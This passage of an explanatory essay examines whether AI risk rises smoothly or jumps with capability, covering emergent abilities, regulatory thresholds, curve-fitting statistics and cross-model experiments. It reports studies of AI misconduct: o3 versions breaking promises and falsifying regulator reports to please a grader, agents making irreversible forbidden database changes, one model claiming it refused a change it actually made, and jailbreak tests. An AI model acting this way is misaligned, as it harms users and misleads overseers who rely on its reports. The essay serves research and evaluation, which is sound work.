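In AI, the process could be systems that build better systems, which then build even better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from evolution that intelligence has thresholds. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and very similar in structure, yet only humans have travelled to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows what made the difference or how far AI systems are from a comparable point. Language and science may have been thresholds for humans but not for AI, which had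 some knowledge of both from the start.

The comparison with fission has weaknesses. Physicists can measure how many new neutrons each neutron produces and calculate how much uranium a runaway reaction needs, but AI researchers have no agreed way to measure how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. That number may also fall as the easy improvements run out, or as researchers wait for experiments to finish and for more computing power.

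The comparison with brains has a weakness too. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate that the largest models grew about a thousandfold in four years, which is more than six triplings, but METR's time horizons followed a fairly steady exponential trend. This is evidence against a simple threshold in size, though there could still be a threshold in some ability, such as long-term memory.

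A runaway process would make risk jump over time, but not necessarily at a particular level of capability. If risk grows as the square of capability, and capability rises a hundredfold in one month, risk rises ten-thousandfold that month, but the plot of risk against capability is still a smooth quadratic curve. The jump appears only when risk is plotted against time, or against something developers control, such as research spending. The jump over time may matter more to a government that needs a year to prepare, and Yudkowsky and Soares give the possibility of such a jump as a reason to act early.

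### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether skills themselves appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

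Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring had created such jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p and earns credit only when all L digits are right, its score is roughly p^L, as with the earlier chain of steps. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score on five-digit answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent, but the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

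"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the jump in performance disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance when only exactly correct answers counted. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, but pointed out that jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where a model does not have to get a long answer exactly right.

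Later experiments found jumps even with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, began to improve only once a model's prediction error in training fell below a certain level. This threshold remained when models were scored by the probability they assigned to the right answer.

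Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) combine parts of both explanations in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested whether the models could add numbers longer than those in their training data. Above a minimum size, models of the same size fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned the skill and one that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, and the two groups remained distinct on a continuous measure of error. Researchers who train only one model of each size will see a jump wherever models of consecutive sizes fall into different groups.

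*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The models abruptly learned to repeat a sequence at unpredictable points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The jump came when several attention heads, the components that select which earlier words a model uses, began selecting the right ones. When the researchers copied these heads' attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, the skill appeared early.

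*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the way models are scored explains some reported jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises researchers to check whether a jump still appears with a continuous score and different prompts, and to look for internal changes that precede it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers used an internal change known to precede a skill to predict when small models would acquire it. The change appeared about 84 percent of the way from the start of training to the point where the skill emerged. The researchers have not shown that this method works for the largest models.

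All-or-nothing scoring suits some harms. If a poison is harmless unless every ingredient is correct, the danger jumps even though skill at each step improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't remove that threshold, but makes it easier to foresee, because p rises visibly while p^L is still close to zero. Because training involves chance, the expected risk before a company trains a model may rise smoothly with the model's size, even though the finished model will either have the dangerous skill or lack it. These experiments used harmless skills, so only direct tests of dangerous skills can show whether they jump too.

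### Thresholds as rules for action

Companies and governments use thresholds to decide when to take precautions, and such a rule makes sense even if risk rises smoothly. Suppose risk is the square of capability and a regulator will tolerate a risk of 25. The regulator should then require action at a capability of 5, even though risk doesn't jump there. A threshold in a policy is therefore no evidence that risk jumps at that level.

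Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three kinds of rule. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm directly. For example, US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply, and a compute threshold is a set amount of training computation. They think that risk thresholds are best in principle but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to support them alone. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which companies can test more easily. Compute is a poor indicator of risk, but developers know it early, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

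According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first company framework with capability thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The first version of this voluntary policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic released a third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The main sections of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in effect since July 8, cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and governance. Its notes on AI Safety Levels, the tiers around which Anthropic built the earlier versions, are now in an appendix.

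The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and it places stricter duties on the provider. The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The rules were due to become enforceable that August, and the European Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments.

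The Commission can change the threshold by itself, through a delegated act. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. A change made for that reason would not be evidence of where risk rises.

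## Which data would tell a line, a power law, an exponential and a threshold apart

Quite different curves can pass close to the same points over a short range of capability. Suppose researchers study systems whose capability ranges from 1 to 4, on a scale with a true zero, and find that risk rises from 1 to 16. The three curves below all pass through both endpoints.

| Capability | Straight line, 5C − 4 | Power law, C² | Exponential, 16^((C − 1)/3) |
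|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 46 | 100 | 4,096 |

Between 1 and 4, the highest and lowest curves never differ by more than a factor of about 2.4. At 10 they differ by a factor of 89. (Risk strictly proportional to capability would reach only 4 at the upper end, so the end points already rule that out.)

Data on harm from systems below capability 5 could not reveal a sharp threshold at 5. If risk followed the square law but jumped by 1,000 at that point, the observed values, which go up to capability 4, would stay the same, while risk at capability 10 would be 1,100 instead of 100. Researchers would need another kind of evidence, such as steady improvement in each skill that a harmful project requires.

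### How many events it takes

Measuring risk usually means counting harmful events, and counts vary by chance. If the events are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of n has a standard deviation of about √n.

Between capability 1 and capability 2, the square law predicts a 4-fold rise in risk and the exponential predicts about a 2.5-fold rise. On a logarithmic scale, these predictions differ by ln(4/2.52), or 0.46. With n events at each level, the standard error of the logarithm of the measured ratio is √(2/n), so the gap equals two standard errors when n is about 37. A study of that size would still miss the difference about half the time, because chance pushes the measured ratio down as often as up. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 74 events at each level, and more if events cluster, as when one software flaw causes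 dozens of incidents.

Researchers can easily collect 37 minor errors. If a harm happens once in a million tasks, 37 events take 37 million tasks.

A change in reporting can hide the difference between these curves. Suppose people report half of the incidents caused by a system at capability 1 and 80 percent of those caused by a system at capability 2, perhaps because journalists have become interested. The higher reporting rate multiplies the apparent rise by 1.6, so a true 2.5-fold rise looks like a 4-fold rise, and the exponential looks like a square law. Collecting more reports would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

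Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to use the rate of such reports to state how common a side effect is. *Missing data as data* gives a simpler example. If 99 percent of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary there is at least rare. The same result from only 10 percent of residents is much weaker evidence of that.

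### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

A straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, although people often rely on it. A power law does form a straight line on such a plot, but other curves can come close. An ordinary least-squares fit on logarithmic axes to the four exponential points between 1 and 4 in the table has a slope of 1.9 and an R² of 0.96. The same fit to the four linear points has a slope of 2.0 and an R² of 0.98. Either result could be mistaken for a square law, even though the data contain no noise.

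Research on cities shows how different curves can fit real data about equally well. Several physicists had proposed that a city's economic output grows as a power of its population. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, reanalysed 366 US metropolitan areas and got an exponent of 1.12 and an R² of 0.96. Most of that fit came from larger populations producing more in total. Even if output per person had nothing to do with city size, a line with a slope of 1 would have had an R² of 0.94. For output per person, the power law's R² fell to 0.24, compared with 0.23 for a logarithmic curve and 0.26 for a logistic curve, which levels off in very large cities. Output per person differed by a factor of only 5.2 between the richest and poorest areas, and Shalizi concluded that this range was too narrow for 366 noisy points to separate the curves.

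A plot of total AI incidents against the number of users would have the same flaw. A plot of total incidents against capability would too, if more capable systems have more users. Incidents per task are a better measure for this purpose, but are likely to look far less orderly.

*The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) replied that an equally good fit by another curve doesn't refute the power law, and looked for city sizes at which the curves' predictions differ. A logarithmic curve fits patent counts in large cities as well as a power law does, but it implies that patents drop sharply in small towns and reach zero at a population of about 200. Data from small towns can therefore help to choose between two curves that fit large cities equally well.

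Weak AI systems could help in the same way, and they are cheap and fairly safe to test. At capability 0.1, the square law in the example gives a risk of 0.01, the exponential gives 0.44, and the straight line gives an impossible negative risk. If researchers watched a system at capability 0.1 for as long as it would take to see 37 events at capability 1, they would expect 16 events under the exponential and fewer than one under the square law. But a very weak system may fail for reasons that no longer matter in strong ones, and a curve fitted to both would then be wrong for both.

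The estimated exponent also depends on assumptions about noise. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, fitted five statistical models to 15 sets of city data. For cinema attendance in European cities, the usual least-squares fit to logarithms gave an exponent of 1.46, which suggested that people in large cities go to the cinema more often. When they let the relative scatter vary with city size, the exponent was 1.00. The usual method gives a village as much weight as a city of a million people, and there are many more villages. They judged four of the datasets linear and seven nonlinear, and could not decide about the other four.

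The usual method also drops every zero, since zero has no logarithm. In AI data, that would remove the systems that caused no incidents, which are the best evidence for a flat stretch before a threshold. A Poisson model can include these zeros.

### Fitting and comparing the curves

Researchers have to choose the capability measure before they compare curves. The same risks can follow a power law in time horizon and an exponential in a benchmark index, so a researcher who tries several measures and keeps the one with the straightest plot has in effect chosen the shape of the curve. Researchers also have to define harm in advance, for the same reason.

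The researcher then fits all the curves to the same data and compares their likelihoods. A curve's likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that curve, with its assumed noise, is correct. Suppose one unit of risk in the example corresponds to 10 incidents. At capability 2, the expected count is 40 under the square law, 25 under the exponential and 60 under the straight line. If researchers observe 36 incidents, then with Poisson noise that count is about 7 times as probable under the square law as under the exponential, and about 220 times as probable as under the line. The count is therefore strong evidence for the square law over the line, but much weaker evidence for it over the exponential.

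Curves with more adjustable constants fit better even when they are wrong, so the comparison has to allow for this. Leitão and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion, −2 ln L + k ln N, where L is the likelihood, k is the number of constants fitted to the data and N is the number of observations. A lower score is better, and they call a relationship nonlinear only when the gap in scores is more than 6. A power law has two constants and a smooth threshold curve has four. With data on 20 systems, the threshold curve must therefore make the data 20 times as probable as the power law does to get the same score.

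A harder test is to predict systems left out of the fit. Suppose the square law is true, and a researcher who knows only the risks at capabilities 1 and 3 predicts the risk at capability 4. The power law gives the correct value of 16, the straight line gives 13 and the exponential gives 27. It is best to leave out the most capable systems, because people want to use the curve to forecast even more capable ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends looking at the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted curve. If the residuals form a pattern, such as the curve being too high in the middle and too low at both ends, the curve probably has the wrong shape.

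Finally, the estimated exponent has a margin of error. Suppose the weaker system is used enough more than the stronger one to produce 37 events at each of capabilities 1 and 4. Two standard errors on the exponent are then about 0.34, so the data would support any exponent from about 1.7 to 2.3. As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, the effect of this uncertainty on the logarithm of a forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data. Here it changes the forecast at capability 10 by a factor of 1.4 in either direction and the forecast at capability 400 by a factor of nearly 5. That margin assumes a power law, so it leaves out the much larger gap between 100 and 4,096 that comes from not knowing the curve's shape.

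Even researchers with much cleaner data have trouble telling curves apart. AI companies use scaling laws to predict how a model's error falls as they add computing power, and they can run as many small training experiments as they can afford. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes an artificial scaling dataset for which two power-law curves both had a fitting error within 1 percent of the best possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the two differed 75-fold in the computing power needed to reach the same performance. In four real datasets, curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the procedure had not found the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of forecasts from all the nearly optimal fits. Anyone forecasting AI risk has more reason to do so, because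 the observations are fewer and noisier.

### Tests for power-law tails

The best-known method for testing power laws applies to the sizes of events. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) first find the smallest size above which a power law might hold, then choose the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. They generate many artificial datasets from that power law. If no more than 10 percent of these deviate from their own best fit as much as the real data do, they reject the power law. Otherwise, they compare its likelihood with that of other distributions, such as the log-normal, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve.

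They applied this to 24 datasets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, including wars, blackouts and earthquakes. Seven failed, and among the 17 that passed, only the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick* was a convincing power law that no other distribution fit as well. In tests on artificial data, samples of 100 events or fewer were too small to reject a power law even when the events came from a log-normal or exponential distribution. Log-normals were hard to rule out even with far more data.

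Much of the reasoning also applies to curves of risk against capability. Researchers can simulate incident counts from a fitted curve, check whether the real counts fall further from it than the simulated ones do, compare rival curves, and accept that the data may not be enough to choose between them. The formula for the exponent does not apply, because it uses the sizes of events but not which system caused them. A thousand incidents from five systems may be enough to study the tail of the size distribution, but they give only five points on a curve of risk against capability.

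Clauset and colleagues showed that fitting a straight line to a logarithmic histogram of event sizes can give a badly wrong exponent. With 10,000 artificial events and a true exponent of 2.5, the estimate was 1.5 or less. This is less of a problem when fitting a curve of one quantity against another. Shalizi, who worked on both problems, notes that such a fit can recover the exponent reliably with enough data. But this is only true if the relationship really is a power law, and the fit doesn't show when it isn't.

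### Rare and very large harms

For the worst harms, researchers often have no events to count. If a system has a probability p of causing harm in each trial, the probability of n trials without harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound of p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without harm, the bound is one in a thousand. A system with that rate would cause about a million harmful events in a billion uses.

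Such a result gives almost no evidence about the shape of the curve. If four systems of rising capability each pass 3,000 trials without harm, the upper bound is the same for all of them, and a line, a power law, an exponential and a threshold can all stay below it. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that testers would notice any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they treat a count of zero as reassuring.

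Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well a safety test with no failures can distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the odds in favour of a harm rate of 1 percent over 0.5 percent fall about fourteenfold. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result lowers the odds by only 23 percent. Even 100,000 trials without a failure could not halve the odds if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

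Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per attempt. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones (figures Kaur invents for illustration). One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a system is dangerous by a factor of nine. Ordinary testing would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if dangerous systems fail on 0.1 percent of prompts and safe ones on 0.05 percent. But a campaign tests whether a determined attacker can cause the harm, so turning its result into a point on a risk curve also requires an estimate of how many such attackers there are.

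The sizes of severe events cause a further problem. If losses have a power-law tail with an α of 1 or less, their average never converges, but drifts upward as data accumulate and jumps whenever a new largest loss occurs. Cyber losses seem to behave this way. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put their α between 0.6 and 0.7. In the data behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), the mean loss is about 160 times the median and larger than 90 percent of the losses.

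Heavy-tailed losses can make risk appear to rise more steeply with capability than it does. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated a tail exponent α of 0.7 for the number of identities lost per data breach. At that value, total losses grow as the number of breaches to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.4, because a larger sample is likely to contain a larger worst case. Ten times as many breaches typically bring about 27 times the total loss. If AI systems caused breaches in proportion to their capability, and the distribution of breach sizes stayed the same, a plot of total losses against capability would suggest an exponent of about 1.4 instead of 1.

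Researchers can avoid part of this by counting events above a fixed size, such as losses over $1 million, and fitting the curve to the counts. Such counts have ordinary Poisson noise even when the average loss has no stable value. But with an α of 0.7, only about one in 126 losses above $1 million exceeds $1 billion, so researchers would need about 4,700 losses above $1 million to expect 37 above $1 billion. Most forecasts of catastrophic harm will therefore depend on assumptions about the tail of the loss distribution as well as the shape of the curve.

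### The ideal dataset

An ideal dataset would cover many systems over a wide range of capability, measured on one scale with a true zero. Time horizon comes closest. It rises nearly 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, a far wider range than in the invented example. But the scale is rough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that a system able to solve a hacking task that takes people 40 minutes can't be expected to solve every shorter one.

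Each system would have equal exposure, meaning the same number of tasks, of the same kinds, from the same sorts of users. In practice, developers release systems in different ways. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply expected harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, lower for restricted access, and may be higher for a model that anyone can download and modify. They chose these factors and most of the other inputs for cyberattacks themselves, as illustrations, and found too little evidence to produce a number for biological attacks.

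Safeguards would have to stay fixed too. Developers tend to put their strongest protections on their most capable models, which lowers the measured exponent, as the planner's safety policy does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. All the systems would also have to run during the same period, because two quantities that each grow exponentially over time form a power law when plotted against each other, even if neither affects the other.

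Telling the four curves apart would require complete reporting of harm and knowledge of how much harm would have happened without AI. Cybercrime data has neither. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but the worldwide estimate also includes spending on defence, so the gap is not all unreported crime. If AI added $50 billion a year, the increase would be undetectable in a total this uncertain.

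The ideal dataset would also measure harm independently of capability. A plot of scores on a hacking test against scores on a programming test compares two skills, so a steep curve between them is not evidence about how many companies will lose data. Nobody could collect such a dataset for severe harms without allowing the harms to happen. Records of road speed and crashes are closer to the ideal than any data on AI, partly because speed has a true zero.

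### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to estimate one part of such a curve. They define uplift as how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Their measure of it, U, is a person's score with the system divided by the score without it. Trials with people take months and new models arrive faster than that, so they suggest a regression that predicts U as a weighted sum of a model's scores on public benchmarks, with weights learned from past trials. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set level. The paper does not fit the regression to any data.

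There is little data to fit a curve to. The review lists nine evaluations on harmful tasks, and only five yield a value of U. These values range from 0.94 to 2.5 and come from different tasks, scoring rules and groups of people. In two trials of planning to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a U of 2.1 in the first and 1.5 in the later one. That difference of 0.6 is close to the 0.8 difference between Claude Opus 4 (2.5) and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 (1.7) within the later trial.

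The ratio U is infinite if nobody can do the task unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has given people an entirely new ability, but a regression can't use an infinite value, so it would have to leave out the most worrying cases. U can also be higher where the gain in score is smaller. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 0.28 with AI and 0.05 without it on a virology test (U = 5.4), and 0.41 and 0.10 on a test about human pathogens (U = 4.0). On a long-form virology test, U was 0.92, meaning that scores were slightly lower with AI. Fitting the number of successes with and without AI, instead of their ratio, would avoid the infinite values.

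The closest thing to a real trial of the idea is Merali's (2025) *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. It randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do ordinary office work with one of 13 models or with none. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by 6.3 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.03. The quality of the models' own work rose with compute, but the quality of the work that people produced with them stayed flat. Benchmark scores measure models working alone, so a regression on them would have predicted an improvement in people's work that did not happen.

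The result also varies between tasks. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators and 13 models, Merali (2024) found that quality did rise with compute, by 0.18 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and that gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. Weights learned from one task or group of users may therefore be wrong for another. This matters a good deal here because researchers would, for ethical reasons, have to learn the weights from harmless substitutes for the tasks they care about.

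The regression could still help decide which models need a human trial first, especially when a model is a small update to one that people have already tested. It is a poor tool for finding the shape of the risk curve because it assumes a straight line. It would also fail at the top of the benchmark's scale. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) requires a benchmark to be relevant to the risk and still able to separate the best models. Suppose U rises by 0.05 for each point on a benchmark and the best model scores 90 out of 100. The regression could then never predict a U more than 0.5 above today's, whatever later systems enabled people to do.

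## Experiments that compare harmful behaviour across models

In an experiment, researchers can give every model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, so exposure stays fixed while the model changes. They usually measure a rate, such as the share of runs in which an agent deletes data it should have kept. Risk also depends on how widely people use the model and how much harm each failure does.

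Few experiments vary only capability. Canale reports in a review that most comparisons of alignment across models cover two to five sizes of one model family, and that none of the deception and scheming studies reviewed varied size in a controlled way. Comparing two sizes can show whether the rate of harmful behaviour rises or falls, but not the shape of the curve. Parameter count is also an ambiguous measure of capability, because a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one.

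### Changing only scale or training

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models from scratch for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 85 on each of three collections of text to see whether the trends depended on the data. The models shared one basic design, and their training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 operations.

In its part on AI risk, the study used questions that Anthropic had published to test for dangerous tendencies, and sorted them into five groups. It measured risk as the average probability that a model assigns to answers matching a risky behaviour. This probability rose with compute for self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence, but stayed flat or fell for scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction). The steepest fall was 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, or less than one point over the whole range.

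Held and colleagues also fit a power law to the ratio between a model's error on one group of questions and its error on another. The ratio's exponent is the difference between the two groups' exponents, so its sign shows on which group models improve faster. But this power law describes how well models predict certain answers, and the models never acted on those answers. A model that has learned from more text may simply be better at reproducing what people write about AI. The models were also text predictors that had not received the later training companies use to turn them into assistants. Even the largest was trained with only a hundred-thousandth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

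Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether larger models make more consistent mistakes. They generally had a model answer each question at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Suppose a small model has a bias of 5 and a variance of 5, and a large model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 3. The large model has less of both, but its remaining mistakes are less consistent because variance makes up three quarters of its error, compared with half for the small model.

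The researchers tested models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. Total error fell with size on both easy and hard exam questions. As models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions but a larger share on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Variance's share rose more clearly with size in small models they trained to imitate a program searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function, because bias fell much faster than variance.

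Random mistakes are easier to correct than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Averaging cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment. They expect the failures of advanced systems on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, most of their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that consistent error could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. They measured how consistent the mistakes were, not how much damage they would do.

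Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined that worry in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. During such a run, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers needed a way to tell them apart.

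The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For a test of honesty, one copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task they could finish only by using it. The researchers gave this test to an early and a late version, with about 300 runs for each figure in the table.

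| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke promises more often than the early one under the first set of documents, and less often under the second. A plot of broken promises against training would therefore slope upwards or downwards depending on what the model had learned about its grader. The gap between the two sets of documents widened similarly in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

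The researchers also tested all four versions with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the versions sided more with the grader as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and found that neither explains the change.

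The researchers did not place the versions on a scale of capability, so their results cannot be used to estimate an exponent. Reinforcement learning also changes skills and tendencies together, because the same rewards that teach a model to solve problems may teach it to work for the grader. Training can change the tendency without any change in model size. The researchers ran the quotation-mark type of test on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and on a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one coding preference, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the copy. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

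*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target, which they can do by breaking a rule. Two of its comparisons between smaller and larger models gave opposite results. Moving from the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss to the 120-billion-parameter version turned 12.5 percent of cases from safe to unsafe. Moving from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model to the much larger Max-Preview turned 16.2 percent of cases from unsafe to safe and only 1.2 percent from safe to unsafe. The researchers suggest that greater capability strengthens whichever already dominates a model's plan, the target or the rule. If so, the exponent for this behaviour could be positive in one family and negative in another.

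### Comparing different models

Researchers usually have to compare models from different developers to cover a wide range of capability, but these models also differ in their training data and safety training. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) makes such a comparison with a new test called AgentRelBench. Nine models from six families worked as agents on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT databases, for 2,128 runs in total. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task.

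Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did damage on seven of the 20 tasks. Four models with 14 to 70 billion parameters each did damage on two or three tasks, and the four most capable models each did damage on one. If parameter count is used as the measure of capability, the drop from seven tasks to one between Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b corresponds to an exponent of about −0.7. But the 14-billion and 70-billion models both did damage on two tasks, so the exponent between them is zero. Khurdi warns that the models differ in family and training as well as capability, and claims only an observed trend.

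The number of tasks with damage is also a poor measure of how often damage happens. One task required an agent to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs on that task, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B each did so in 1 of 16. These numbers are too small to rank the three models, and a single test run would miss the problem in Opus 84 percent of the time. Counting damaging runs also leaves out severity, so a run in which one agent wrongly reassigned 189 customer cases counts the same as any other damaging run.

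Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly common, so the rates don't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use. The method does avoid grading only what the agent wrote, an error that could distort other comparisons. In 12 of 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused, and a study with that error would have counted those runs as safe.

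Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) compared the advice of 15 models in *HearsayBench*. They wrote 400 messages from people whose circumstances rule out the usual advice, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. The messages only hint at these circumstances. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on several measures. One measure, which the researchers call "capability", is whether the person could act on the advice. It is called feasibility here for clarity. Two other measures cover physical and social harm, and higher scores mean safer advice.

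Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility but 0.09 lower on safety. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on feasibility and 0.11 higher on safety. No model averaged above 3.1 on safety. The researchers conclude that safety does not follow capability.

The scores of all 15 models are more encouraging. Feasibility and safety correlate at about 0.92, because the four weakest models also gave the least safe advice. Among the other 11, the correlation is about 0.65, and each extra point of feasibility goes with only about 0.2 points of safety. Safety therefore seems to improve at the bottom of the range and level off further up. Part of the correlation could come from the judge, since the same model gave both scores. A scale from 1 to 5 also has no true zero, so an exponent can't be calculated from these scores. Nobody followed the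 advice, so it isn't known how much harm it would have done.

The correlation between capability and misalignment depends heavily on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.45, ignoring its sign, between capability and one measure of misalignment in 21 models. When the researchers added 19 newer models, it fell to 0.16, and among the newer models alone it was 0.07. After the researchers adjusted for capability, a model's developer accounted for about a third of the variation in safety ranks on one of two safety measures and more than half on the other. On one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), half of the 22 models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish between those 11.

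*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) reports that more capable agents were more likely to do harm when attacked.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

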